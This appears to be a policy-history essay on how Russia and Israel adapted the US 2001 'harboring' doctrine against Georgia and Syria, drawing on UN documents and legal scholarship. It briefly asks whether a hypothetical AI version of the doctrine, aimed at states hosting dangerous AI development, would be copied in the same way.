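# How Other States Copied the US Harboring Doctrine, and Whether an AI Version Would Be Copied Too

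## What the harboring doctrine claimed and what would count as copying it

The harboring doctrine is the US position, adopted in September 2001, that the United States may treat a government that shelters terrorists like the terrorists themselves. When the United States went to war in Afghanistan that October, it used the doctrine to justify fighting the Taliban, who ruled most of the country, as well as al-Qaeda, the group behind the 11 September attacks. Russia, Israel, Colombia, India, Pakistan, Iran and others have since argued in similar terms that threats, air strikes or raids were justified because another state was sheltering a dangerous group. An argument of this kind is a harboring claim. The state that makes it is the claimant, and the state where the accused group is located is the host state.

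Knowing how much these governments took from the American example could help predict whether states would copy an AI harboring doctrine. Under such a doctrine, which is so far hypothetical, a state would coerce others for hosting AI development that it judged dangerous or unauthorized. If governments borrowed the US doctrine as cover for other aims, they might well borrow an AI version too.

### The formula of September 2001

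On the evening of the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush (2001), in *Address to the Nation on the Terrorist Attacks*, promised, without naming a country, that the United States would draw "no distinction" between the terrorists responsible and "those who harbor them". Nine days later, Bush (2001), in *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, accused the Taliban of "sponsoring and sheltering and supplying terrorists" and argued that a regime that aids and abets murder is committing murder. He told the Taliban to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, close every training camp and let Americans inspect the sites, or share the terrorists' fate. He then stated a general rule that, from that day on, the United States would regard any nation that "continues to harbor or support terrorism" as a hostile regime.

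Because the rule says "continues," a government that stopped would fall outside it. A year later the administration narrowed the wording again. *Strengthen Alliances to Defeat Global Terrorism*, a chapter of the White House's 2002 National Security Strategy, refers to those who "knowingly harbor" terrorists. On paper, at least, that excludes a government unaware of a cell on its soil.

### What the UN Charter and the two resolutions allow

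The law on the use of force starts from Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which forbids the "threat or use of force" by member states against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Because the ban covers threats, it can apply to a government that has only announced that it may strike.

Ashley Deeks's *Unwilling or Unable* (2012) lists three situations in which one state may lawfully use force on another's territory. The host state's consent makes force lawful in at least some circumstances. The UN Security Council may authorize force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if it finds a threat to the peace and considers measures such as sanctions inadequate. A state may also act in self-defense, a right that Article 51 of the Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs", and only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. The state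 must report to the Council immediately, and its response must be necessary, proportional and close in time to the attack.

Article 51 does not specify who has to carry out the attack, and lawyers disagree about this. Deeks reports that some hold that only states can commit an armed attack in the Charter's sense. Others would count an attack by a private group if a state is legally responsible for it, and a third camp, which includes Deeks, would count it even if no state is responsible. Requiring state responsibility creates a problem for a harboring claim. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic pointed out in a comment on *Colombia's Incursion into Ecuador and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, that states are usually not responsible for the acts of groups they merely harbor, as opposed to groups they control.

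The United Nations press release *Security Council Condemns, 'in Strongest Terms', Terrorist Attacks on United States* (2001) records that the Council adopted Resolution 1368 unanimously on 12 September 2001. Its members then included Russia and Colombia, both of which later made harboring claims of their own. The members recognized the right of self-defense and stressed that those "aiding, supporting or harbouring" the perpetrators would "be held accountable", but did not specify by whom or how. They also expressed the Council's own readiness to "take all necessary steps". The American delegate repeated Bush's no-distinction formula at the meeting, but it does not appear in the resolution.

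The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)* on 28 September under Chapter VII, and it binds every state. Each state must deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts, prevent them from using the state's own territory against other states, and give them no support, "active or passive". The preamble recalls a duty from 1970 not to acquiesce in organized activities directed at terrorism abroad. The Council also created a committee to monitor compliance and called on states to report to it within 90 days. No paragraph permits one state to attack another for breaking these duties. A state can therefore cite Resolution 1373 to argue that a host state has broken its duties, but it still needs Article 51 or another lawful ground to use force.

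Some officials read the Council's position more broadly. Jean-David Levitte, the French ambassador to the UN, said that September that Resolution 1368 already authorized doing what was needed to bring the organizers to justice, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. Washington did not rely on that reading when the war began. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001), the American ambassador, John Negroponte, told the Council that US forces were acting in self-defense under Article 51, and he mentioned neither resolution. He wrote that the Taliban had made the attacks possible by letting al-Qaeda use their territory as a base, and had refused to change their policy. According to the United Nations' *Press Statement on Terrorist Threats by Security Council President*, the Council's members "took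 note" of this letter and a British one, which fell well short of authorizing the action but was also far from objecting to it.

### The "unwilling or unable" test

Many states that later claimed a right to use force have relied on a narrower idea than Bush's. Deeks describes a test for a state that has suffered an armed attack by a group based abroad and has decided it must use force against the continuing threat. Before using force without the host state's consent, the attacked state must ascertain whether the host is "willing and able to address the threat posed by the nonstate group". If it is, the attacked state must leave the job to the host, but if the host is unwilling or unable, the attacked state may use necessary and proportional force to suppress the threat. In an emergency, before the Council has had time to act, the attacked state makes this judgment itself.

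Deeks complains that neither states nor scholars had worked out what the judgment requires. Drawing on two centuries of practice, she proposes that a claimant should prefer the host's consent or cooperation, ask the host to deal with the group and give the host adequate time to do so, assess its control and capacity reasonably, consider the means it proposes, and weigh past dealings with it. She concludes that the test, as states used it, did not seem to limit them effectively. She assumes that states regard the test as the right one, but other lawyers dispute that it is law.

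The "unwilling or unable" test overlaps with the harboring doctrine but differs from it in two ways. A weak government that fights a group and loses is "unable" under the test, but nobody could fairly accuse it of harboring the group. The test also permits force against the group, whereas Bush's formula covered the government too, and in October 2001 American forces hit Taliban military installations as well as al-Qaeda's camps. A state that bombs one camp under the test is therefore claiming a much narrower right to use force than the United States claimed in 2001.

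### Harboring is not preemption

Many writers treat the harboring doctrine as part of a larger "Bush doctrine", a label that has caused a lot of confusion. Gerard Alexander, in *International Relations Theory Meets World Politics*, notes that the administration used the term narrowly, for its policy on nations that harbor terrorists, while others define it almost exclusively by preventive war. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, in *Establishment looking down its nose at 'moose-hunting rube'*, counted four successive meanings. He had coined the phrase in June 2001, before the attacks, to describe the administration's habit of abandoning treaties. Harboring was the second meaning and preemption the third.

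Preemption is the use of force against a threat before an attack has occurred. In *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, another chapter of the 2002 strategy, the White House argued that it had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who strike without warning. It would act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack. Gary Guertner (2007), in *European Views of Preemption in US National Security Strategy*, objects that this stretches preemption, a response to an imminent attack, into preventive war, a response to dangers that may grow over time. The case against the Taliban did not depend on this broader concept, because the attack had already happened. It was new in how far it extended responsibility for that attack.

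The administration helped blur the line between the harboring doctrine and preemption, since the strategy's chapter on terrorism contains both the harboring sentence and a promise to act preemptively against terrorists. European governments still distinguished the two. Guertner reports that they broadly endorsed the Afghan war as legal but disagreed with Washington over preemption against states. Anyone looking for copies has to make the same distinction. Guertner quotes Vladimir Putin as saying that if preventive force became established in international practice, Russia would have the "right to act in a similar way". This is decent evidence that Putin borrowed preemption, but on its own it doesn't show that he borrowed the harboring doctrine.

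### The four steps of a harboring claim

A full harboring claim has four steps. In the American case, all four took place within the 26 days between the attacks and the start of the war.

1. Accusation. The claimant publicly charges a host state with sheltering a dangerous group, as Bush charged the Taliban on 20 September.
2. Demand. The claimant sets out what the host must do. Bush's list went beyond al-Qaeda to jailed foreigners and the safety of aid workers, and he declared it closed to negotiation. The content of a demand is informative, since a list that no government could meet suggests a claimant with little interest in compliance.
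3. Reserved right to act. The claimant announces that it may use force, sometimes well beyond the case at hand. Negroponte wrote that self-defense might require action against "other organizations and other States". Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, said that this one sentence had "caused some anxiety among the membership", Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported. The Americans had told him that they were only keeping their options open.
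4. Coercion or force. The claimant carries out the threat, or applies pressure short of it. American forces began their attack on 7 October, 17 days after Bush's demands.

States that invoke the doctrine may stop before using force or skip earlier steps. By Krauthammer's account, Washington first applied the policy to Pakistan, when Secretary of State Colin Powell gave President Pervez Musharraf a seven-point ultimatum to drop the Taliban and support the attack on Afghanistan. Musharraf gave in, and the matter ended without an American attack on Pakistan. In May 2011, US forces entered Pakistan to capture or kill Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, without making a request first, because American officials feared that a warning would compromise the raid. Deeks infers that the officials had judged Pakistan unwilling or unable to act.

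### Three things a state can copy

A state can copy an earlier state's words, legal grounds or conduct. Each kind of copying needs its own evidence, because a president can quote Bush without using military force.

Evidence that a government copied the doctrine's words would be a distinctive phrase that it first used after September 2001, ideally with the source acknowledged. "No distinction" between terrorists and those who harbor them is distinctive enough, but "unwilling or unable" is not, because governments were already using it before 2001. Deeks finds that Israel used it at the Security Council in 1978 and 1981 to defend its operations in Lebanon, and that Turkey used it about Iraq in 1996. The Israeli delegate in 1978 was quoting a legal work from 1961. The word "harbor" is also weak evidence, since a government could have taken it from Resolution 1368 or from NATO, the Western military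 alliance. Guertner recounts that NATO members agreed in November 2002 on a concept that referred to acting against terrorists "and those who harbor them".

Claimants give their legal grounds mostly in letters to the Security Council and in statements by their government lawyers. Citing Article 51 is weak evidence of copying, because any state pleading self-defense has to rely on it. A claimant that cites Resolution 1373 is using law made after the attacks, but has not necessarily adopted the American argument. The legal scholar José Alvarez, quoted in the Opinio Juris post, suggested in 2003 that the Council's response might signal a new rule under which harboring a group, or perhaps mere negligence in controlling it, could make a state responsible for the group's violence and justify military action against that state. A claimant that asserts this rule is much closer to the American position.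 The best evidence of copying would be an official naming Afghanistan in 2001 as the precedent.

Conduct is the hardest of the three to attribute to copying. States were crossing borders after armed groups long before 2001, and Deeks lists 39 cases over nearly two centuries in which a state used force on another's territory without consent, mainly in response to attacks by such groups or by third states. A raid's resemblance to an American one is therefore weak evidence of copying. A change in the claimant's own practice would be stronger evidence, for example if it began to strike the host government's forces where it had previously hit only camps. Planning papers or memoirs in which officials describe working from the American model would be better still. Even then, however close the resemblance, the claimant might have acted the same way without the American example.

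### Copying and pretext

Whether a claimant copied its justification is a separate question from whether the justification is a pretext, meaning that it is not the claimant's real reason for acting. Suppose a group based across a border kills hundreds of people and the government there refuses to act against it. The leaders of the attacked state may repeat Bush's sentence word for word because other governments accepted it once, and still mean it sincerely. A government that wants a strip of land or a more compliant neighbor can invent a story about sheltered terrorists without borrowing anything from the US.

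The first state to make a claim may also be insincere. Guertner lists several European worries, including that the United States used the attacks as a "pretext for unilateralism". In 2002 the White House warned other nations not to use preemption "as a pretext for aggression", which suggests that its drafters had seen the risk of imitation.

Comparing a state's texts and operations with earlier ones can show that it copied the doctrine, but not whether it used the doctrine as a pretext. The useful evidence for that is how the state responded when the host offered to meet its demand, whether it used force against the accused group or something else, and whether it stopped once the group was gone.

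## Russia's threat against Georgia over the Pankisi Gorge

On the first anniversary of the September 11 attacks, Russian President Vladimir Putin accused Georgia of failing to act against terrorists in its Pankisi Gorge, demanded their extradition and reserved the right to use force in self-defense. Russia never openly carried out the threat. Within a month, Putin and Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, had agreed to cooperate on their border, and by the end of the year Georgia had extradited several men whom Russia wanted. A harboring claim can evidently win concessions without a war, although Russia's threat was not solely responsible for these, since the United States was also pressing Georgia to clear the gorge.

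### Who was in the gorge

The Pankisi Gorge is a valley about eleven miles long in northeastern Georgia, near Chechnya, a region of southern Russia where separatists were fighting for independence. After Russian troops moved into Chechnya in 1999, up to 6,000 Chechens fled to the gorge, as Nichol writes in *Georgia's Pankisi Gorge* (2003), a report for the US Congress. About 7,500 people already lived there, most of them Kists, ethnic Chechens with family ties to many of the refugees.

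Fighters came to the gorge along with the refugees, and Georgia was partly unable and partly unwilling to act against them. The government had little control over the gorge, and it tolerated former rebels as long as they lived quietly. Nichol adds that some Georgians may have seen the refugees as leverage, because Russia was backing separatists in Georgia's breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

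For years Georgian officials played down the number of fighters. Evidence that emerged by early 2003, some of it from Georgia's Security Ministry, indicated that four Chechen commanders together had roughly 560 to 660 men, and that a Jordanian led another 80 to 100 foreign fighters. According to Nichol, the evidence also suggested that the rebels and their foreign allies had set up at least two training camps in late 1999 and controlled the gorge by 2002.

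In late 1999, soon after the camps appeared, Putin asked Georgia to let Russian troops pursue rebels across the border and to police the border jointly. Georgia always refused to admit Russian troops. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2002), Shevardnadze argued that letting them through to attack Chechnya from behind would shift the war into Georgia. Russia was making these demands nearly two years before Bush announced the harboring doctrine, so it could have copied only the justification from him, not the demands themselves.

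### Air strikes that Russia denied

In July 2002 about sixty Chechen guerrillas attacked Russian forces just north of the Georgian border, and tension between Russia and Georgia rose quickly. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both countries belong, had monitors on the Georgian side. Its chairman announced on 2 August that the monitors had seen evidence of a bombardment near the village of Girevi that week, according to Civil Georgia's *OSCE Expresses Concern with Increased Georgian-Russian Tension* (2002).

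A deadlier raid followed on 23 August. The OSCE (2002) announced that day that monitors at Girevi had seen numerous aircraft flying from north to south between 5:15 and 6:00 in the morning, and had seen flashes and heard detonations several minutes later. The announcement did not name Russia, but on 24 August the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2002) cited credible reports that Russian military aircraft had bombed villages indiscriminately and killed civilians.

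The United Nations' *Press Conference by Georgia* (2002) records that Georgia's ambassador to the UN, Revaz Adamia, put the toll at three dead and seven injured. When reporters asked how he knew the planes were Russian, he answered that they had come from the north and that no other state could have flown such a mission. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of another candidate. According to CACI Analyst (2002), a journal on Central Asia and the Caucasus, the Russian government denied carrying out the raid and suggested that it might have been part of an operation by US-trained Georgian troops. Adamia complained that Moscow had ignored proposals for a joint investigation.

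Russia denied carrying out the August bombing, so it could not also defend it as lawful, and it made no harboring claim for it. Three weeks later it made a harboring claim for other strikes, but it never acknowledged carrying those out.

Georgia had announced in mid-August that it would send police and security forces into the gorge. Civil Georgia's *Putin Slams "Peaceful Squeezing Out" of Terrorists from Pankisi* (2002) dates the start of the operation to 23 August, the day of the raid, while Nichol dates the first deployments to 25 August. VOA, another US government broadcaster, reported that about a thousand troops took part. They sealed off the gorge with checkpoints, some guarded by tanks, and met little resistance, largely because the fighters had been given notice and most had left. Nichol reports that some crossed into Chechnya and others scattered along Georgia's borders with other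 parts of Russia. By 12 September Georgia claimed to have arrested ten criminals and a French citizen with alleged terrorist links.

Putin wrote to Shevardnadze on 4 September that a "tactic of peaceful squeezing out of terrorists" was unacceptable, Civil Georgia reported. He wanted Georgia to disarm the fighters, arrest them and extradite them to Russia, and he offered to help. He had a point, because pushing the fighters out of the gorge and toward the Russian border could leave Russia worse off.

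### Putin's statement of 11 September

A week later Putin spoke on television to his security chiefs in the Black Sea resort of Sochi. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, had the text circulated to the Security Council as document S/2002/1012. Lavrov's *Letter dated 11 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative* (2002) shows that Putin opened with the anniversary. He spoke of the Americans killed in 2001 together with the hundreds of Russians who had died in apartment bombings in 1999, then described Chechnya as a place where al-Qaeda had been active. By speaking on that date, he could present Russia's war in Chechnya as part of America's war.

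He then turned to "territorial enclaves" outside the control of national governments that are "unable or unwilling" to counter terrorism, and named the Pankisi Gorge as one. "Unable or unwilling" is almost exactly the test that Deeks describes. With that wording, he did not have to show that Georgia had chosen to shelter anyone, and he allowed that governments might fail "owing to the most diverse circumstances". The next day he sent harsher letters to Bush and other leaders in which, according to Nichol, he accused Georgian leaders of "conniving" with the terrorists. That charge of complicity was much closer to what Bush had said of the Taliban.

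Putin's boldest claim was that people who had helped to prepare the American attacks had "dug in" on Georgian territory, together with the men behind the apartment bombings. He said that nobody could deny this and that foreign sources had confirmed it, but he named no sources or suspects. The public evidence was thin. A week earlier, CBS News had reported an alleged intercept of a phone call in which an operative of Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan told someone in Georgia that the first phase of the attacks had succeeded. Such a call would suggest that al-Qaeda had a contact in Georgia, but it would not show that the plotters had moved there.

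Putin's claims about the apartment bombings had more basis, because at least two suspects had been in Georgia. But Georgia had already extradited one of them, Adam Dekkushev, in July, according to *Patterns of Global Terrorism 2002* (2003), by the US State Department's Office of the Coordinator for Counterterrorism. Putin did not mention this when he complained that Georgia had not handed over the bombers.

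He demanded the immediate extradition of both groups, and complained that Georgia was also holding armed men it had arrested after a failed attempt to enter Russia in June. Georgia could meet part of this demand by handing over its prisoners, but it could not extradite unidentified accomplices of the September 11 hijackers.

Putin made his legal case in one sentence of the statement. If Georgia could not establish a security zone along the border, continued to ignore Resolution 1373 and did not stop the raids into Russia, then Russia would "reserve the right to act in accordance with Article 51". He cited the resolution to argue that Georgia had broken a duty, and Article 51 of the UN Charter to argue that Russia could use force. He did not explain why raids by small bands amounted to an armed attack, or why Russia could respond on Georgian soil if Georgia was not responsible for them.

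Finally, Putin ordered plans for special operations in case the fighters tried again to break into Russia, and told the General Staff to report on "the possibility and expediency" of striking reliably identified terrorist bases during pursuit operations. He did not threaten the Georgian army or government, so he was claiming much less than the United States had claimed against the Taliban. He also said that none of this would be necessary if Georgia controlled its own territory, and that he hoped to agree on joint measures when he met Shevardnadze in October. Shevardnadze cited these closing remarks when he told reporters that Russia was not preparing to attack.

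Putin made his statement nine days before the White House published the 2002 National Security Strategy, so he cannot have drawn on its chapter on preemption, though he could have picked up the general idea, which Washington had announced months earlier. The PONARS Eurasia policy memo *Quod Licet Iovi* describes a "short romance" between Russia and the American policy in August and September 2002, when a pro-government news site called preemptive strikes on terrorists "the doctrine of common sense". On 20 September, Senator John McCain called Putin's approach "an opportunistic twist" of Bush's preemption policy, in a speech quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organization. But Putin was mostly claiming a right to respond to raids that had already happened, so his statement was closer to the harboring doctrine than to preemption.

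The wording of Putin's threat is weak evidence that he copied the American doctrine. He didn't use Bush's "no distinction" formula, and governments had used "unable or unwilling" for decades. Resolution 1373 was new law, but any state could invoke it. The better evidence is that he made the threat on the anniversary of September 11 and alleged a link to the hijackers, since Russia needed neither to complain about Chechen raids. Putin evidently expected the American precedent to help him, especially with an American audience.

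### Georgia's reply

Four days later Georgia answered at the UN with document S/2002/1033, *Identical letters dated 15 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Georgia* (Adamia, 2002), which forwarded a letter from Shevardnadze. He argued that Putin had confused cause and effect. Shevardnadze wrote that Russian forces "could not or would not" keep the Chechen war inside Russia, which turned the accusation of being unable or unwilling back on Moscow. Putin had partly conceded the point in his letter to Security Council members, where he said that Russia's successes in Chechnya had "forced the guerrillas to move their bases to Georgia", according to an RFE/RL (2002) report from Moscow.

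Shevardnadze also disputed Russia's legal argument, calling its reading of Resolution 1373 "somewhat arbitrary" and its reference to Article 51 misplaced. He reasoned that Georgia had not attacked Russia and that the armed men crossing the border were mostly Russian citizens. Lawyers who count attacks by private groups as armed attacks would not accept the first reason, and the fighters' citizenship has little bearing on whether Georgia was doing enough to stop them.

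His strongest argument drew on Georgia's war of 1992 and 1993, when, he wrote, Russian special services had helped send Chechen fighters into Georgia under Shamil Basayev, whom Moscow now regarded as its chief terrorist. When Georgia protested, Russia replied that it was not responsible for "volunteers" and that Georgia must secure its own borders. If his account is accurate, Russia had rejected the same duty it was now accusing Georgia of breaching.

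Shevardnadze offered to admit a group of OSCE experts, including Russians, who could visit "any site at any time". This was much the same access that Bush had demanded of the Taliban, though by then many of the fighters had left. The letter's weakest claim was that OSCE monitoring had shown no threat to Russia from Georgia, and Georgia's own evidence contradicted it within months.

### The American response

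The United States told Russia of its "unequivocal opposition" to unilateral Russian action in Georgia and offered to mediate. It had more trouble explaining why Russia lacked the right of preemptive action that the United States claimed against Iraq. Undersecretary of State John Bolton, who was in Moscow that week, disputed Russia's claim to the same right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Diplomat Tries to Cool Down Russian-Georgian Dispute*. He called it "a question of prudence and judgment" and said that the facts in Georgia and Iraq were very different. His argument was about when to use the right and didn't settle whether Russia had it.

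Secretary of State Colin Powell came closer to conceding the principle. On 24 September he said that the United States "would not lecture to the Russians" on self-defense, though he argued that a brief use of force would not solve the problem and reminded Georgia that it, too, was obliged to stop terrorism. Nichol notes that reports of al-Qaeda members in Georgia created dilemmas for the American policy of holding governments responsible for terrorists on their territory. Applied literally, Bush's rule might have covered Georgia, even though its government was friendly and had asked for American help.

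The United States treated Georgia as willing to act against terrorists but too weak to do so alone. Shevardnadze had asked Bush for counterterrorism aid in October 2001, and the resulting Georgia Train and Equip Program formally began in May 2002. Up to 150 American personnel were to train as many as 2,000 Georgians over 21 months, at a cost of $64 million. They started with staff officers, then taught four battalions and a company skills including marksmanship, reconnaissance and mountain tactics. The American commander said the training would help Georgia "deny safe haven" to terrorists, but that his own troops had no intention of going near the gorge, according to the Pentagon news report *American Troops Training, Equipping Georgian Military*, published by DVIDS.

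Putin had accepted the program. In May 2002 he and Bush pledged to work with Georgia against terrorism "while upholding Georgian sovereignty", in the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2002). Training a host state's troops is an obvious alternative to force when the state is weak rather than hostile, but it is slow. The first battalion, of 558 men, finished training in mid-December, more than two months after the crisis had eased.

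### How the threat lapsed

On 16 September Shevardnadze ordered his forces to step up the operation, but on 25 September several dozen rebels who had allegedly come from Georgia clashed with Russian troops. Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, warned that this attack might finally lead to a Russian incursion. Georgia began air patrols of the border two days later, and on 30 September Shevardnadze declared the gorge clear of terrorists.

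The two presidents met in Moldova on 6 October, as Putin had proposed in his statement. They made their security ministers responsible for border matters and agreed to set up a joint early-warning system. Border officials later signed accords on parallel checkpoints and some cooperation over patrols. In October, Georgia extradited to Russia five of the thirteen Chechen fighters captured near the border in August, and in December it extradited a second suspect in the apartment bombings. Russia did not get the right to send troops into Georgia, which it had wanted since 1999.

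In December an armed group that had reportedly left the gorge during the operation crossed back into Georgia from Russia to commit crimes. Shevardnadze said he had "made a big mistake" by not paying attention to the terrorist threat, and announced a nationwide operation. Putin praised him for it.

### Grievance or leverage

Russia's security complaint was real, since fighters had been using Georgian territory, some had attacked Russian troops, and Georgia had done little about it for almost three years. Russia had also complained consistently since 1999, and its threat receded once Georgia began to cooperate, as one would expect if Moscow mainly wanted the raids to stop. The United States gave some support to this view in February 2003, when it designated three Chechen groups as terrorist organizations, though it stressed that this did not permit Russia to violate Georgia's sovereignty.

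Russia's conduct in August and September is harder to explain as self-defense alone. The reported casualties of the 23 August raid were villagers, and the raid came just as Georgia was about to act. Olcott and Kuchins's *Russian-Georgian Relations and the War on Terrorism* (2002), the summary of a panel held that October, includes an account by the analyst Zeyno Baran, who had just returned from Georgia. She said Georgians had noticed Russian rhetoric growing more bellicose as Georgia's operation neared completion. She also said Russia had blocked an attempt on 20 September to set up a three-way commission to settle the dispute. If Russia had been worried only about the fighters, it would have had good reason to welcome both the operation and the commission.

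The panelists suggested several other motives. Martha Brill Olcott thought Russia wanted the ability to intervene in Georgia at will, a share of Caspian energy and, above all, a say in who succeeded Shevardnadze. A planned oil pipeline through Georgia would weaken Russia's near-monopoly over Caspian exports, and Shevardnadze blamed the pressure partly on this. Fiona Hill considered the war in Chechnya the main motive. She reported that many in the Russian elite now believed Russia would have won long ago if Georgia had not colluded with terrorists, which was a convenient explanation for a war that was going badly.

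Some suspected that Russia would tolerate an American war in Iraq in exchange for Washington tolerating a Russian incursion into Georgia. Bolton denied any such deal, and the panelists thought one unlikely. Nichol reports that other observers believed Putin was mostly trying to get the United States to pressure Georgia, and if so, the threat worked reasonably well.

These explanations are compatible. Russia seems to have had a real grievance, and its threat was more than a pretext, since the fighters were in the gorge and Russia eased off when Georgia began to meet its demands. But Russia also seems to have pressed the grievance harder than it needed to, because pressure on Georgia was useful for other reasons. The claim about the September 11 plotters looks like the least sincere part of the threat.

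### Preventive strikes, 2003 and 2004

A year later Russian officials began to claim a broader right, this time citing American practice. On 6 October 2003 Ivanov said that Russia might use force over instability in other former Soviet states or a direct threat to Russian citizens there, if diplomatic and economic pressure failed. Three days later Putin said that Russia, too, would be entitled to strike first "if this practice continues to be used around the world", according to RFE/RL (2003). Shevardnadze said, "Russia means Georgia when it talks about preemptive strikes."

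Putin presented the policy as reciprocal. Dawn reported that he told Al Jazeera Russia was against preventive strikes but would reserve the right to do the same if other nations kept making them a priority. He was in effect offering to give up the claim to a right of preventive strike if the United States did.

The condition had disappeared by September 2004. After militants seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and 335 hostages died, General Yuri Baluyevsky, the head of the armed forces, promised to "liquidate terror bases in any region". Georgia's defense minister immediately asked whether he meant Georgia, although most military analysts believed Georgian forces had by then largely dislodged the rebels from the Pankisi Gorge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Warns of Preemptive Strikes*. One of those analysts, Alexander Golts, doubted Russia could carry out such strikes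 effectively because it had trouble finding the rebels' bases even inside Chechnya.

That December, Ivanov made the most explicit appeal to the American example. He said that Russia might strike terrorist bases anywhere in the world with conventional weapons, and that "precedents have already been set in Afghanistan and Iraq", according to Dawn's *Russia 'has right' to hit terror bases* (2004). He also claimed a legal basis in Resolution 1566, a newer Security Council resolution that he said let any country protect itself against terrorism. This is much stronger evidence of copying than anything in Putin's 2002 statement, because a senior official cited the American wars as his authority. But he cited them together, although the case for war in Afghanistan rested on an attack that had already happened and the case for war in Iraq rested on one that might come. Ivanov was claiming the broader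 right to strike before an attack, and citing Afghanistan made that right look better established than it was.

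## Israel's strikes on Syria, Lebanon and Qatar

Israel has made harboring claims against three very different host states. In October 2003 it bombed a training camp in Syria, and in the summer of 2006 it fought a month-long war in Lebanon. In September 2025 it struck a compound in Qatar that housed negotiators from Hamas, the Palestinian group that had attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Unlike Russia, which denied bombing Georgia, Israel openly defended all three operations, so its reasons can be compared with its targets. Over those years Israel also came to treat a much broader range of conduct as harboring. It accused Syria of training and directing bombers, but it struck Qatar while Hamas's leaders were there for talks in which Israel was taking part.

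### The camp at Ain es Saheb

On 4 October 2003 a suicide bomber killed 19 people in a beachfront restaurant in Haifa, Israel. Islamic Jihad, a Palestinian armed group with headquarters in Damascus, claimed responsibility. By the next morning Israeli aircraft had fired missiles at Ain es Saheb, a site just northwest of Damascus. RFE/RL (2003) described the strike as Israel's deepest attack in Syria in three decades.

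The UN Security Council met that afternoon at Syria's request. According to the record of its *4836th meeting* (2003), Israel's ambassador, Dan Gillerman, accused Syria of giving Islamic Jihad and similar groups safe harbor, training, money and logistical support. He said recruits at Ain es Saheb learned to assemble bombs, prepare suicide belts and set up cells before going back to Palestinian territory.

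He also accused Syria of directing attacks, which is much worse than tolerating a camp. He named three men who he said passed instructions from officials in Damascus to cells in the West Bank and Gaza, and said one of them had admitted a role in many attacks. His most damaging evidence was a January 2002 broadcast on Syrian state radio in which, by his account, the announcer boasted that Syria had turned its soil into "a training camp, a safe haven and an arms depot" for Palestinian revolutionaries.

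If this was accurate, Israel had a stronger case than Russia had against Georgia. The Georgian government had little control over the Pankisi Gorge, whereas nobody doubted that Syria's government controlled the outskirts of its own capital. Israel had also sent warnings through European and American intermediaries for several weeks, according to the Middle East Intelligence Bulletin (2003), a journal sympathetic to Israel. The journal argues that killing Islamic Jihad members in the West Bank could not stop the group, because its operational leaders were in Damascus and sent orders directly to independent cells. If so, as long as Israel respected the border, it could fight only the people those leaders sent.

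Gillerman relied on the same two texts that Putin had used a year earlier. He cited Resolution 1373 to show that Syria was breaking its duties, and Article 51 to justify the strike, which he called "measured" and said was meant to prevent further attacks. He also wrongly told the Council that Syria had voted for Resolution 1373. Syria did not join the Council until January 2002.

Israeli officials drew the American parallel fairly openly. Gillerman said that Syria's request for a debate was comparable only to "the Taliban calling for such a debate". Avi Pazner, a government spokesman, said that any country that harbors, trains and encourages terrorists "will be responsible to answer for their actions", a remark that the Jewish Journal's *Attack Forces Israel to Strike at Syria* (2003) describes as an echo of Bush. These statements are decent evidence that Israel borrowed American language,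 but not that it copied American conduct, since Israel had raided armed groups in neighboring countries for decades before 2001.

Pazner was making a harboring claim, because he held a host state responsible for an attack that had already happened. As often happens, this was soon confused with preemption. Two days after the strike, Prime Minister Ariel Sharon vowed to hit Israel's enemies "in any place and in any way", and RFE/RL took this to suggest that he was adopting Bush's doctrine of preemption. Sharon may well have wanted that broader right.

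The weakest part of Israel's case was the link between the camp and the Haifa bombing. Gillerman did not say that the bomber had trained at Ain es Saheb. Another group, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine–General Command, said that the site was its own disused base and that the strike had injured the one civilian guard, according to a chronology by the Institute for Palestine Studies. But American officials said that intelligence showed the group training there earlier in 2003, and that someone had since been renovating the camp, probably for Islamic Jihad, according to a New York Times report cited by the Middle East Intelligence Bulletin.

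Syria's version was harder to believe. *Identical letters dated 5 October 2003 from the Permanent Representative* (Mekdad, 2003) forwarded the Syrian foreign minister's claim that Israel had hit a civilian site and was fabricating pretexts to export its internal crisis. Syria then sealed off the site and kept reporters out.

Even so, the strike looks more like a warning than an attempt to stop the people behind the Haifa bombing. After two bombings on 9 September, Israel had already approved a list of targets that included the camp, and some Israeli officials said they had timed the strike to fall "between classes". Sharon's spokesman, Ra'anan Gissin, called it a "very clear, focused message" to Syria to start dismantling the groups on its territory. Self-defense has to be necessary to deal with an attack, and bombing a nearly empty camp to send a message does not fit that requirement well.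 But that does not make the self-defense claim a pretext, because Israel wanted Syria to stop supporting these groups and the camp it hit belonged to one of them.

### How the Council received the Syrian claim

Most Council members condemned both the bombing and the strike, according to PBS (2003), but objected to the strike on different grounds. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, made the fullest legal argument. He said that the Charter allows force only in self-defense against a direct attack or with the Council's authorization, and that Israel was exploiting the campaign against terrorism for other purposes. Spain called the strike a "patent violation of international law" and warned against reprisals, and France also considered it unlawful. Germany called it unacceptable, but focused more on the damage to peace in the region than on the law.

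Britain came closest to accepting Israel's accusation, though it rejected the strike. Its ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, called the strike unacceptable, but he said that terrorists were attacking Israel and that "they are being permitted to do so". He then cited Resolution 1373 and said that anyone in a position to act had a heavy responsibility. Russia urged restraint on all sides and did not call the strike unlawful. Doing so would have been awkward because Russia had made its own threat against Georgia a year earlier.

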